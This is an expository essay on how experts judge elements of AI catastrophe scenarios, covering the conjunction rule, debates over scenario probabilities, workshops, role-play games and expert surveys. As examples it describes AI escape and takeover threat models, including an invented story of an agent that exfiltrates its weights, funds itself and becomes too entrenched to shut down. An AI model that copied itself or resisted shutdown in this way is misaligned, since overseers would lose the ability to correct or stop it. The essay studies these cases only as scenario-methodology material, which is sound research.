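# Judging the plausibility of elements in AI catastrophe scenarios written by experts

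## What is being judged, and what "plausible" can mean

An AI catastrophe scenario describes how artificial intelligence could cause very large harm, as a sequence of events from a starting situation to an outcome. Researchers, forecasters and safety staff write these scenarios, alone or in workshops, and then usually ask other experts which parts look unlikely. Depending on the answers, the writers may keep a doubtful part, reword it or remove it. "Catastrophe" has no fixed threshold in this work. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) review techniques that companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) could borrow from other dangerous industries. They use "catastrophic" loosely, for widespread and significant harm such as several million deaths or severe disruption of the global political order, up to and including human extinction.

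In the 1950s, Herman Kahn and his associates at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, wrote scenarios to show the US Air Force that quite different sequences of events could lead to nuclear war. According to the history in Millett (2009), *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, Kahn always stressed that his stories were hypothetical, not predictions. Corporate planners then took up the method and changed the meaning of the word. For Pierre Wack at Royal Dutch Shell and Ian Wilson at General Electric, a scenario was a future state of affairs, regardless of the steps that led to it. Spaniol and Rowland (2018) observe in *Defining scenario* that practitioners still dispute many aspects of scenario planning, but not the usefulness of scenarios. The AI catastrophe scenarios considered here are chains of events, like Kahn's, so an expert can doubt a particular step.

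An invented example is short enough to take apart:

> In 2029 an AI company hands the monitoring of its research agents to another AI system. One night in June an agent copies its weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to rented servers abroad. An engineer sees the traffic and tells her manager, who has a product launch in four days and tells no one else. The copy earns money from freelance work and rents more servers. By the time a government finds out a year later, hospitals and payment firms in three countries depend on services the copy runs, and no minister will order a shutdown.

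An *element* is a part of a scenario that can be judged on its own. It can be an event (the copying), a capability (the agent is able to earn money), a decision (the manager's silence) or a background condition (one AI system watches over others). A *failure mode* is a distinct way something goes wrong, and many different stories could illustrate the same one. In the example, the failure mode is roughly that the people with the authority to stop a dangerous system hear about it only when stopping it has become too costly. It doesn't depend on June, freelance work or even copying. *Elicitation* means collecting experts' judgements by a fixed procedure, for instance by asking twenty of them the same question about the manager, separately and in the same words.

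Experts most often write such stories to find risks that nobody had listed, by reasoning forward from the present and examining the result. The stories also help with planning. An official who has drafted an emergency shutdown procedure, for example, can check where it would fail in the story. A scenario can also test an abstract argument, and much of the case for AI escaping human control is abstract. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) summarise several such arguments in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, including one by the philosopher Leonard Dung with four premises. The premises are that developers can build AI capable of disempowering humanity by 2100; that somebody will build it, because rival actors cannot coordinate on holding back; that it will have the wrong goals, because giving it the right ones is extremely hard; and that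 it will try to disempower people, because doing so helps with almost any goal. Trying to turn those premises into dated events with particular actors shows which of them need more work.

### Four questions behind one word

Someone who asks an expert "is this plausible?" may want to know whether the thing could happen at all, or how probable it is. They may also be asking whether the writer describes it realistically, with people and machines behaving as they would in real life, or how good the evidence for it is.

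The copying is possible because weights are a file, and files can be moved. An expert might put its probability at 2% for that company in that month, but much higher for some company at some time before 2040. The passage is not very realistic. A security engineer would object that so large a file could hardly leave overnight over a connection that the company watches, though a slow leak over several weeks would fix this without changing the rest of the story. The evidence is thin and mixed. Uuk and colleagues, whose rubric defines plausibility by the quality and direction of evidence, had only two studies of autonomous replication to assess, and their findings conflicted. Both studies tested systems available up to mid-2025, so what a system of 2029 could do remains an open question.

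An expert who writes "implausible" beside this element could mean that it is improbable, that the writer has described it badly, or that nobody has given evidence for it. A badly described element needs a rewrite, and one without evidence needs a search for some, but an improbable element may need no change.

Probability and strength of evidence are the hardest of the four to keep apart. *Borrowing from Keynes' A Treatise on Probability* (Derbyshire, Feduzi and Runde, 2023) retells an example from Gärdenfors and Sahlin in which Miss Julie can bet on three tennis matches. She knows everything about the players in match A and expects a very close game. She knows nothing about the players in match B. She has heard only that match C is between a professional and an amateur, and she does not know which is which. She has reason to give each player a 50% chance of winning in all three matches. Yet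 many people would bet only on match A, and learning which player in match C is the professional would move the figure close to 0 or 100%. Experts on a panel may also give the same probability on different evidence. If a form records only the number, it will not show that one expert gave the manager's silence 30% after years of reading accident inquiries, while another did so because 30 sounded about right.

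Writers on scenarios have not settled on one of these senses. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (Wiek, Withycombe Keeler and colleagues, 2013) calls a scenario sufficiently plausible when it holds enough evidence for people to consider it "occurrable", which combines possibility with evidence. *The concept of plausibility in a risk analysis context* (Glette-Iversen, Aven and Flage, 2022) reviews the definitions in use and concludes that plausibility combines likelihood with a judgement about the knowledge behind it. It recommends stating both explicitly, using an imprecise probability (a range, such as 1 to 10%) and a rating for the strength of knowledge. This seems clearly right for elicitation, since nobody can recover the two judgements from a combined verdict afterwards.

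Neither of these definitions covers realism. Schmidt-Scheele (2020), in *The Plausibility of Future Scenarios*, comes closer, since she draws on narrative theory and linguistics as well as philosophy of science and cognitive psychology. She also explains how assessments of plausibility vary with the method used to build a scenario. If so, a panel judging a story is also partly judging how it was built.

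### Why detail lowers probability

Two things together cannot be more probable than either of them alone. This is the conjunction rule, and it follows from how probabilities multiply:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) ≤ P(A)

P(B given A) is a *conditional probability*, the probability of B if A has happened. It cannot exceed 1, so multiplying P(A) by it either lowers P(A) or, if B is certain given A, leaves it unchanged.

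Suppose there are 100 equally likely futures, and in 10 of them an agent copies itself out of the company. In 4 of those 10, a manager hears of it and keeps quiet. Both events then happen in 4 of the 100 futures (10% × 40% = 4%). However likely the manager's silence is, the combined probability can't exceed 10%. Yet in psychologists' experiments, people often judge a combination of events more likely than one of the events alone when the added detail makes a better story.

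Every detail that was not already certain therefore lowers a scenario's probability, and these reductions compound quickly. A story with ten elements, each of which has an 80% chance given the ones before it, has a probability of about 11% as a whole. A panel could go through it line by line and agree that each step was likely, even though the whole story will probably not happen. Objecting that a long scenario is "unlikely" as a whole is thus not very informative, because nearly all long scenarios are.

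The low probability of a story is also not a good reason to dismiss the failure mode it describes. The failure occurs whenever the story comes true, so it is at least as probable as the story, and it may be much more probable because other stories can end the same way. Suppose the 2029 story, with all its particulars, has a 0.5% chance of coming true, and is one of forty mutually exclusive stories that end in the same failure, each with that same chance. The failure then has a probability of at least 20%.

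Defenders of scenarios can rely too heavily on this arithmetic. A failure can be likely even when one story about it is unlikely, but someone still has to show that the other thirty-nine routes exist. If all forty pass through one element, such as an AI system that acts to avoid being shut down, then the probability of reaching the failure by those routes cannot be higher than the probability of that element, and an expert who doubts it has cast doubt on every route. Doubt about the manager's launch date barely affects the probability of the failure. How much an objection to an element matters depends on how many other routes to the same failure rely on that element.

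### Finding failures and forecasting

A scenario meant to find failures succeeds if readers notice a way of failing that they had missed, even if none of its events ever happen. It has to be possible, and realistic enough for conclusions about defences to apply to the real world, but its probability hardly matters at this stage. Missing a failure mode is also worse than including a far-fetched story, because the story wastes an hour of reading while the missed failure mode gets no defence at all. Koessler and Schuett separate the steps for companies in the same way. They place scenario analysis under risk identification and leave likelihood to a later stage, risk analysis, where they put the Delphi technique, a procedure for collecting and collating expert forecasts. Deciding whether a risk is acceptable comes after both.

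Forecasting needs a stricter standard because somebody will act on the probability. A forecaster needs a stated event, a date and a probability that people can later compare with what happened. The 2029 story does badly by that standard. A simpler claim that leaves out the manager, such as "before 2032, some AI company loses control of a copy of one of its models", would serve a forecaster far better. But the manager makes the story useful for finding failures, because his role leads readers to ask who at the company has a duty to report, and to whom.

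The other purposes fall somewhere in between. A planner first wants the full list of failures, then rough probabilities for dividing a budget. When a scenario is used in an abstract argument, how plausible it must be depends largely on the claim. One coherent, possible story is enough to answer a sceptic who says catastrophe could not happen, but it gives very little support to the claim that catastrophe probably will happen.

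### The dispute over probabilities in scenarios

Scenario planners have argued for about half a century over whether to attach probabilities to scenarios. The argument developed in work on oil prices and consumer markets, so it applies to AI only by analogy, but both sides had to deal with long time horizons and expert opinion.

Wack opposed attaching probabilities to scenarios. He thought that Shell's managers relied far too heavily on statistical forecasts and would have treated a scenario with a number on it as another forecast. Millett, who supports using probabilities, describes the opponents' objections. Once one scenario is labelled "most likely", the others get less attention, although the least likely may be the most threatening. Figures also make the estimates look more precise than they are. And teams can usually agree on which scenarios are plausible, but rarely on how probable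 they are. Derbyshire and colleagues report a more technical reason for Shell's refusal. Probability measures assume an exhaustive list of mutually exclusive outcomes, and nobody can list outcomes that nobody has imagined. They also cite John Maynard Keynes, who wrote in 1937 that there was no scientific basis for calculating the probability of such things as the price of copper twenty years ahead. In a separate paper, *The siren call of probability*, Derbyshire questions the widespread use of probability in thinking about the future, including in Delphi studies, which often ask experts for probabilities. He also points to the known drawbacks of relying on observed frequencies. For AI catastrophes, there are no past cases from which to calculate a frequency.

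Millett answers from experience of more than 100 scenario projects. He reports that planners say they treat all scenarios equally, but then drift towards the ones they find most interesting, which tend to reflect the company's culture and wishful thinking. Assigning probabilities, he argues, makes them consider likely futures that they dislike and explain their reasoning, which exposes hidden assumptions. Battelle, the research organisation where he worked, used a computer program to do this. Experts chose up to 24 factors, gave each one two to four possible states in a target year, and assigned every state a starting probability. They then judged how far each state would raise or lower the chances of every other. The program adjusted the probabilities until each state either occurred or did not, and ranked the resulting combinations by how often they came up. The experts never had to guess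 the probability of a whole scenario. However, Millett helped to develop this software and does not compare these projects with ones that did not use probabilities, so his evidence is a practitioner's testimony, much like that of the Shell school.

The objection about exhaustive lists is strong against dividing 100% among four or five scenarios but much weaker against judging a single element, because an agent either has or has not copied itself out of a company by a given date, and those two outcomes cover every possibility. Keynes's objection still applies to single elements, since the number may have no basis, and the best available reply is to record the strength of the evidence next to it. The conjunction rule applies even to people who refuse to use numbers. A planner who never writes down a percentage is still wrong to think the story with the launch date is more probable than the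 same story without it.

Derbyshire and colleagues propose replacing probability with what Keynes called evidential weight, roughly the amount of evidence behind a judgement. In their version of scenario planning, a team identifies the broadest and most critical factors, then builds its scenarios around the two with the least evidence behind them. By this method, the element of an AI scenario with the weakest support could most deserve a scenario of its own, even though a panel may be quickest to strike it out.

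Some participants now think the two camps have drawn the line between plausibility and probability too sharply. Ramirez and Selin (2014), in *Plausibility and probability in scenario planning*, argue for a wider range of ways to combine the two, though they call their findings tentative. Millett supports using probabilities when the team has the time and the budget, understands probabilities as revisable judgements, and works for people who trust numbers. He adds that probabilities usually take more time, research and thought than a workshop provides. A panel with a single afternoon can still say which elements are impossible, which ones the writer has told badly, and which ones it knows of no evidence for. It would do better to leave percentages for another day than to produce them in the last half hour.

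## Collecting scenarios and having them criticised

Before an expert can judge any element, an organiser has to decide what authors may submit and who will criticise it. No published study appears to have compared different choices using the same AI scenarios. There are only accounts of particular events, mostly by the people who ran them. These accounts are most useful for showing at which stages of the process elements disappear.

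### Homework and opposing teams

In February 2017, about 40 scientists, cybersecurity specialists and policy experts spent a weekend at Arizona State University debating how AI could go very wrong. The organisers were Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, the physicist Lawrence Krauss and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. According to a Bloomberg report that TechCentral republished, they asked participants to submit worst-case scenarios as homework. Each scenario had to be realistic, meaning based on technology that already existed or appeared possible, and set five to 25 years in the future.

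The organisers then pooled the submissions with other suggestions, including their own, into six areas, with one bad outcome for each. Krauss (2017) told participants this four days before the workshop, in *Adverse Outcomes & Teams for Origins Project Scientific Workshop*. The workshop booklet, Arizona State University's *Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), has a text on each outcome: market manipulation, AI propaganda, a war that starts through false signals, cyber weapons that spread by themselves, a program that takes over its company's computers, and a slow handover of human decisions to AI advisers. Each text credits one or more named people and unnamed "others", so a reader cannot tell who wrote which step or what the organisers dropped when they merged the entries.

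Each outcome had a chair, a red team and a blue team, with four or five people on each team. The red team looked for ways to make the outcome more damaging, longer or harder to stop. The blue team looked for ways to prevent it, limit its damage or spot it early. A session lasted 85 minutes, with 10 for the chair's presentation, 15 for each team and 45 for open discussion.

None of these instructions was to judge whether the scenario is plausible. Plausibility came up anyway, because a blue team that shows how defenders would notice an attack also gives a reason to think it would fail. The scenario in the session on cyber weapons was a program that hides, adapts and escapes onto the wider internet. The blue team argued that an attack using advanced AI would need a lot of computing power and communication, which would make it easier to detect. The red team thought attackers could easily hide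 behind something innocuous, for instance by getting innocent people to play an addictive video game.

This is a typical plausibility dispute. It concerns one element (nobody notices the attack), and each side offers a mechanism that somebody could investigate. But the debate did not settle it. The press reported a verdict that the blue team had done "not well", but this came from John Launchbury of the US defence research agency DARPA, whom Arizona State University lists on the red team for that session. The organisers had also assigned the teams their sides, so the exchange shows which arguments are available, but not what anybody believed. To find out what participants believe, an organiser has to ask them after the debate, when they no longer have a side to defend.

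### What an entry rule removes

The rule about realism had its effect much earlier, while participants were writing at home. A participant who leaves out a step because it seems unrealistic gives no reason, and nobody is there to disagree. Red teams, blue teams and open discussion can only consider the steps that remain. The wording makes this worse, because "realistic" and "appears possible" are different standards, and participants have to guess which one the organisers care about.

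A time limit causes a different problem. An author whose scenario takes forty years to unfold must either drop it or speed it up, and critics may then call the faster version implausible. The organisers in Arizona set a limit of 25 years, ending in 2042, but did not enforce it strictly. This helped one scenario, in which an AI system that advises doctors works very well and gains access to more and more data. By 2040 it begins to manipulate patients into healthier habits, and by 2050 such systems govern how people live, without transparent human control. If the scenario had stopped in 2042, it would mostly have described a successful health service with some ethical problems.

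Still, there are good reasons to have some rule. Six sessions of 85 minutes take eight and a half hours, so the organisers could not have discussed forty separate stories. A shared time horizon also lets a blue team talk about institutions that exist. But a demand for realism adds to a bias that expert groups already have. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024), a survey of methods by a researcher who chaired one of the Arizona sessions, lists groupthink and conservatism among the risks of interdisciplinary expert groups. Avin adds that government exercises to gather expertise tend to avoid areas of high uncertainty or disagreement, which may be the ones that need the most attention.

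A better rule would limit length and number but let authors include elements they doubt, as long as they say so. The contributors to one Arizona scenario did this by labelling its last step "Stretch". The organiser can also ask every author for a short list of what they left out because it seemed unrealistic. This takes five minutes, and otherwise the organiser won't know what the entry rule has removed.

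### Criticism until it stops

In June 2021, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, held a two-day online workshop for writing "vignettes", short histories of the future that focus on AI. The workshop had almost no entry requirements. In *Vignettes workshop*, Kokotajlo (2021) told prospective participants that they needed neither literary talent nor realistic views about the future, since the idea was to write down what they had and improve it. People could also attend only to criticise.

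AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021) describes a method in which authors draft scenarios, ask for comments on their realism, and revise them, repeating the last two steps until "realism critiques subside". The method has no systematic way of choosing an unbiased set of scenarios. Kokotajlo gives two examples of the criticism he had in mind. A critic might ask whether the US government would do something at that point in the story, or ask the author to explain why and how twenty nations promised not to build a certain kind of AI.

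These questions suit AI Impacts' purpose, which was to check that abstract views about AI have plausible concrete versions. It applied this check to proposals for a safe future as well as to stories of extinction. Someone who believes that an international treaty would solve the problem learns a lot from trying and failing to write a plausible scene in which twenty governments sign it. The project also aimed to improve participants' intuitions, reveal recurring themes and produce examples across the range of possible futures. The method needs no budget and hardly any preparation, and it lets other people see odd ideas in a first draft before anyone removes them.

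The weak part of this method is the rule that revision stops when criticism subsides. Criticism may subside because the story has no unrealistic elements left, but also because the critics are tired or have grown used to the story. If they raise twelve objections to the first draft, five to the second and one to the third, the author can't tell from these numbers whether the story got better or the readers got bored. An easy test is to give the third draft to people who have never seen it. If they raise ten objections, the drop in objections from the original critics was little evidence that the story had become more realistic.

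Critics can also object more easily to what a scenario contains than to what it leaves out. Kokotajlo's question about the US government does point to an omission, but what is missing is an expected reaction to events in the story. Nothing in a story about stolen model weights would lead a reader to ask about a quite different failure, such as supervisors slowly losing the skill to check an AI system's work. Repeated rounds of criticism should therefore remove strange elements faster than they add missing ones. This is a prediction from the nature of the task, since nobody appears to have counted.

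Finally, the four steps don't require anyone to write down what changed. The security engineer who doubts the overnight copying in the 2029 story will stop objecting whether the author slows the leak down or deletes the copying. Both revisions satisfy the stopping rule, but the deletion may also remove a failure mode from the story, and someone who reads only the final version won't know that the author could have slowed the leak instead.

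### Letting players make the decision

A critic who reads that the manager in the 2029 story tells no one about the strange traffic can only say whether this sounds likely. In a role-play exercise, someone plays the manager, with a product launch four days away, and must decide what to do while other players pursue their own interests. The organiser then sees whether the player tells anyone.

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes more than 30 role-play games, each with between three and 70 participants. Participants played presidents, company heads and other powerful people. A game usually had four to eight turns, each representing one or two years. In each turn, the players negotiated, chose public and private actions, and then heard from the facilitator how the world had changed.

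The case for role play comes from research on human conflicts. Avin and colleagues cite work by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who found that both experts and novices were very bad at predicting decisions in a conflict when they only imagined themselves in the other person's position. Groups who took on the roles and interacted predicted the actual decisions much more accurately. This supports role play for AI scenarios only by analogy, because nobody yet knows the real decisions to compare the players' choices with. The same review cites experiments in which people interpreted identical material differently depending on the role they were given, which is a reason not to rely on a single group.

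Avin and colleagues ask players to be realistic without being too conservative. As a rule of thumb, one action in ten should be one that the player thinks has only a 10% chance of being taken. This may sound like an invitation to write wild stories, but the arithmetic supports it. If a story contains ten independent decisions, and each has a 10% chance of going an unusual way, the probability that none of them does is

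0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

With twenty decisions, the chance of no surprises falls to about 12%. The sequence without surprises is still more probable than any other single sequence, but most sequences contain at least one surprise. Critics who remove every unlikely decision from a long scenario will make it far more orderly than real history tends to be.

The early games grew into Intelligence Rising, in which teams play the American and Chinese governments and two large technology companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Many catastrophe scenarios require a company to release a very powerful system despite warnings, and one result bears directly on this step. In almost all the games, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy the most advanced AI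 the choice to delay. No team delayed because of imminent safety concerns, even though many players knew the safety arguments well and had made them to other teams during the game.

This is more informative than asking the same people whether a company would wait, but it is still fairly weak evidence about companies. Players lose nothing if their imaginary world ends, the game has victory conditions, and deployment comes near the end of the game, when caution has little time left to help. Some teams did pause development earlier, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues say this often led to better outcomes, though they concede that such caution may be less realistic.

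The players are also not the people they portray. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in the United Kingdom and seven in the United States, and players were more comfortable in Western roles than in Chinese ones. They tended to portray the Chinese government as taking AI safety seriously. This shows how a mostly Western group interested in AI risk imagines that government, which may or may not be how it would behave.

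### The facilitator's idea of what is possible

Players choose what to attempt, and a facilitator decides whether it works. In the early games, these decisions depended heavily on the facilitator's own understanding of technology and politics, which Avin and colleagues call a "world model". Intelligence Rising added dice, numerical resources and a fixed chart of technologies, but the facilitator still had to make many judgements on the spot. Facilitators handled some questions differently, including how safe an advanced AI system turned out to be.

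The problem is clearest when a facilitator's ruling is reported as a finding. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that governments could nationalise AI companies more easily in China than in the United States. They also explain that when the American team tried it, the facilitator demanded extra checks to represent opposition in Congress or legal challenges from the company. These checks are sensible, but they mean that the difficulty was partly built into the game, so the results do not confirm it. Treaties are a better case because the players themselves decided whether to comply. After an agreement to limit AI development, the facilitator could ask each party in secret whether it would comply, and usually at least one defected, although the facilitator had told them how easy it would be to cheat.

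Designers build some assumptions into the game before anyone plays it. They made AI progress faster than their own median estimates so that players would consider the possibility. To their surprise, actual progress in the following years was closer to the game's pace than to their estimates. Choosing the pace they found most realistic would have made the game less accurate. In other respects the game was too conventional. It gave the leading roles to large companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft, but start-ups went on to produce much of the most innovative AI. Players can reject an action they find implausible, but they have little chance of noticing that an important actor is missing.

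Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of this. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it, supplied the reflections and co-wrote the paper. They describe one remedy from military wargaming, a "white cell", which is a person or group whose only job is to rule on actions. Repeating a game also helps. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on a RAND exercise in which participants advised the US president during a massive cyberattack that the government struggled to trace. RAND ran the same scenario four times with different people. A decision that recurs across such groups is less likely to be the quirk of one group, though any mistake in the shared scenario affects all four runs.

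### How *AI 2027* combined the methods

Kokotajlo, who had helped run the vignette workshop, later combined written criticism with role play on a much larger scale. He leads the AI Futures Project, the non-profit behind *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 that follows the development of superhuman AI, much of it month by month. The writers wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped the whole scenario and repeated the process. They say they drew on about 25 role plays, often called tabletop exercises, and on feedback from more than 100 people, including dozens of experts on AI governance and dozens on the technology.

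AI Futures Project's *About Us* gives two counts of its exercises, more than a dozen with hundreds of people and over 30 in all, and mentions hundreds of reviewers of the text. These figures are compatible, but they measure only effort, and a reader can't learn from them which elements the reviewers doubted or what the writers did about it.

The exercises could also test only part of the scenario. In the version that the AI Futures Project offers to other groups, 8 to 14 people play for four hours. They start in April 2027 of the scenario, when an American company has just built an AI that surpasses human programmers and China has stolen it. The organisers chose this starting point because they consider it the last one that is anywhere near a robust prediction. Players can therefore show how governments might react to the theft, but not whether it would succeed. For evidence on whether it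 would, the scenario depends on forecasts and on comments from people who know about computer security.

The scenario still drew criticism after all this reviewing. It has two endings, a "race" that goes badly and a "slowdown" in which people keep control. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk, calls the race the only realistic path and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the AI Futures Project wrote the slowdown by asking what would most likely lead to human control from the same starting point. The most likely route to an unlikely outcome can easily contain unlikely steps, so a critic who calls those steps improbable may be right without having found a mistake.

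The team paid for more objections after publication, offering $100 for an error, at least $250 for an argument that would have changed the scenario substantially, and $2,500 for a good alternative scenario. It also invited readers to write a new branch from the point where they thought the story first went wrong. Other organisers would do well to copy this, because a critic who writes a branch must name the element they reject and say what would happen instead, and a prize for whole alternatives rewards people for finding what the original left out.

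### Choosing a format and keeping a record

Opposing teams suit an organiser who mainly wants defences, because half the participants spend the session looking for them. The Arizona workshop seems to have done well at this. CSER, the Cambridge research centre that Tallinn co-founded, got practical leads from it, including new regulation for automated finance and healthcare. The organiser should keep every submission as it arrived, including those that nobody debated, and note which parts went into each merged scenario. For each disputed element, the organiser should also record each team's best argument and the participants' own views once they have left their teams.

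Vignettes suit a small group with little money, or a person who wants to find out whether an abstract belief survives being written down as a story. They are also the easiest format in which to lose an element without noticing. Saving all the drafts is not enough, since nobody will compare ten versions of a document to find out why a sentence vanished. A log with one line per objection is much more useful. For the invented 2029 story it might look like this:

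| Element in the draft | Objection | What the objection concerns | What the author did |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights leave overnight | The file is too large to go unnoticed | Realism | Changed it to a leak over several weeks |
| The manager tells no one | Most managers would report it | Probability | Kept it |
| The copy earns money from freelance work | Nobody has shown that an AI could do this unaided | Evidence | Deleted it; no other scenario covers how a copy would pay for servers |

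The last line shows why the log is worth keeping. The author may have had good reason to delete the element, but the log leaves a gap that someone can fill later.

Role play is worth the extra effort when a scenario depends on what several parties would decide under pressure. It is a poor way to find out whether a technology is possible, because the rules or the facilitator will already have settled that. The record should therefore show whether each important event came from a player's choice, a die roll or a facilitator's ruling. It should also include any objections to the premise and the debriefing, in which Avin and colleagues ask players what surprised them and where they disagreed with a ruling. Players of Intelligence Rising often resisted a future in which one company became rich enough to "capture the future". Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this may reflect a sound view of markets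 or a difficulty in imagining something unfamiliar, and they point to the East India Company as a precedent. They recorded the objection without changing the scenario, so other people can still judge which explanation is right.

The notes have to be made on the day of the game. Intelligence Rising had a form for recording the main events of each game, but facilitators filled it in for only 17 of the 43.

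## Asking experts to rate elements one at a time

When critics read a whole scenario, they object to the parts that bother them and pass over the rest, so the author can't tell whether they accept the other steps or just didn't think about them. An organiser can avoid this by splitting the scenario into elements and asking every expert to rate each one. Anyone can then sort and average the ratings, but it is easy to trust the averages too much, because they don't show whether the experts understood the question in the same way.

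### Turning a story into questions

Suppose two experts rate how likely it is that "the engineer's warning goes nowhere" in the 2029 story. One answers 10% because an alarm would reach a whole security team, not a single engineer. The other answers 10% because managers fear the consequences of hiding such a warning. They give the same rating but doubt different elements, and each doubt would call for a different revision.

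Splitting a scenario into smaller questions helps experts rate it, up to a point. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) describe how SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, builds numerical models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. They argue that small elements are easier to estimate, because the expert has fewer things to keep in mind, and that they show which step matters most. But they also give reasons to stop splitting. An expert asked whether a state's hackers would get into a network can draw on knowledge of how such attempts usually end, whatever the route, whereas a form that lists particular routes will leave some out. Experts may also imagine different mechanisms for each small part, so their combined answers don't describe a coherent sequence of events.

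Their rules are to split a step until an expert can estimate it, leave out details that the outcome does not need, and avoid counting the same obstacle twice. They stop splitting when choosing the parts would introduce more error than making a single overall estimate. By these rules, the launch date in the 2029 story doesn't belong on the form, but it can stay in the story because it helps readers understand the manager. The copy's freelance work should become "the copy obtains enough money to rent more servers", since the copy could also get the money through theft or a human accomplice.

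More detail also requires more knowledge to fill it in. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. Participants doubted that extra complexity is worth adding when the data are poor, because a detailed model can give a false sense of accuracy. An organiser with eight experts and one afternoon should probably put ten or fifteen elements on the form rather than sixty.

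The wording has to specify the event, the actor and the period. "A manager ignores a warning" is almost certain to happen somewhere. A better version would be: "Staff at a leading AI company detect a model's weights leaving its network. How likely is it that the first manager they tell has informed nobody else a week later?" Experts can still disagree about how likely this is, but they are less likely to interpret the question differently.

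The remaining choices are which scale to use, whom to ask, and whether to ask about likelihood and harm together or separately. Two surveys of AI experts, from 2022 and 2026, differed greatly in these choices, and both were published in enough detail to show the consequences.

### The 2022 survey of 47 conditions

In *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022) listed elements and had experts rate them before assembling stories, the reverse of how most scenario writers work. They divided the future of advanced AI into 14 dimensions, such as how fast the technology changes, who builds it and how countries compete over it. Each dimension had three or four possible states, called "conditions". The paper gives a total of 47 conditions, but its results table lists 46.

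The three researchers, all at the National Intelligence University in the United States, looked for respondents very widely. They approached AI companies, universities, machine learning researchers, and analysts in defence and intelligence, as well as online forums and conferences on the risks of AI. For each condition, one question asked how likely it was to occur. A second asked what overall impact on society and security the respondent would expect if it did occur. They ended up with 79 surveys on likelihood and 42 on impact. These are some of the averages, on a scale from 0 to 1:

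| Condition | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Fast transition, from human-level AI to superintelligence in minutes, hours or days | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| AI arms race between countries | 0.67 | 0.86 |
| AI systems that seek power or resources as the main technical danger | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| High-level AI arrives within 20 years | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| A single laboratory or government program has the system | 0.38 | 0.75 |
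| High-level AI arrives in 20 to 40 years | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| The United States, Europe or a close ally develops it first | 0.78 | 0.20 |
| Companies and governments cooperate | 0.37 | 0.13 |

Asking about likelihood and impact separately is useful for conditions like the fast transition, which had the highest impact of all the conditions but a fairly low likelihood. A single question about how seriously to take it would have mixed the two judgements inseparably. An organiser who kept only conditions above 0.5 for likelihood would exclude both the fast transition and arrival within 20 years.

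Kilian and colleagues attribute the much lower completion rate for the impact question to its greater difficulty. It required speculation and value judgements, as respondents noted in their comments. The researchers suggest that such "what if" reasoning comes more naturally to people in policy, government and long-range risk analysis than to scientists. If so, the people who answered about impact may have differed from those who answered about likelihood, and a reader who compares the two columns is partly comparing two groups.

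The impact ratings also depend on the respondents' own worries. Respondents gave 0.20 to a Western country developing advanced AI first and 0.66 to a country in the Asia-Pacific region. A panel in Beijing might well have reversed these figures. An organiser can reduce this problem by asking about something more definite than "impact", such as deaths or the number of countries without electricity.

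Respondents described their own expertise as basic, intermediate or expert. Those with basic knowledge gave widely scattered ratings, while the other two groups stayed closer to the average and varied less. Kilian and colleagues think that newcomers are drawn to extreme values and that people become more moderate with experience. This may be right, but people in the same field also read the same papers, so their agreement does not prove that they are correct. It is better to report the groups separately, because a middling overall average could come from experts who chose the middle or from beginners who chose both ends.

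Some conditions were awkward to rate because their definitions combined several claims. For example, "misuse" as the dominant risk meant both that the alignment of AI with human goals was under control and that cyberattacks and disinformation were getting worse. A respondent who expected many more cyberattacks but no solution to alignment had no good answer, and a reader could not tell which claim the rating referred to.

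### Why these averages are not probabilities

The likelihood averages look like probabilities, and the paper itself often writes them as percentages. But the three answers about when high-level AI would arrive add up to far more than 1:

0.42 + 0.66 + 0.43 = 1.51

The last figure is for arrival after more than 40 years. If each respondent had divided 100% among the three periods, the averages would also have added up to 100%. The periods overlapped slightly, since the first ended in 2040 and the second began in 2035, with a similar overlap in the 2060s. But the overlap could explain the total only if respondents had put about half of their probability into those few years. The ratings for which region gets there first have the same problem, as they add up to 1.59.

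Kilian and colleagues presented the survey as an exercise in ranking conditions along a spectrum, and found that participants understood it better that way. They did not intend a forecast, so the 0.45 for a fast transition means that experts placed it below the two moderate transitions (both 0.55) and above the slow one (0.33), not that they saw a 45% chance of it. The numbers are useful for comparing conditions within a dimension, but not for multiplying together or comparing with a company's limit for acceptable risk.

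The other difficulty is that the conditions depend on one another. When some participants raised this, the researchers told them to rate each condition independently and leave the connections for later. The reason was practical, since 46 conditions form 1,035 pairs, which is too many questions to ask a volunteer.

The instruction discards information that a scenario writer needs. Suppose an expert thinks that a fast transition has a 70% chance if a new algorithm suddenly makes much better use of existing computers, and a 10% chance otherwise. She considers the algorithm as likely as not. Her overall figure is

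0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 10% = 40%

Two experts asked to rate a fast transition on its own might both give it a 40% chance for different reasons. The first thinks it is quite likely if a particular algorithm has already appeared and less likely otherwise, while the second thinks the chance is 40% either way. An author who sees only the two ratings might tone down the transition in a story where the algorithm has appeared, even though the first expert would have accepted it there.

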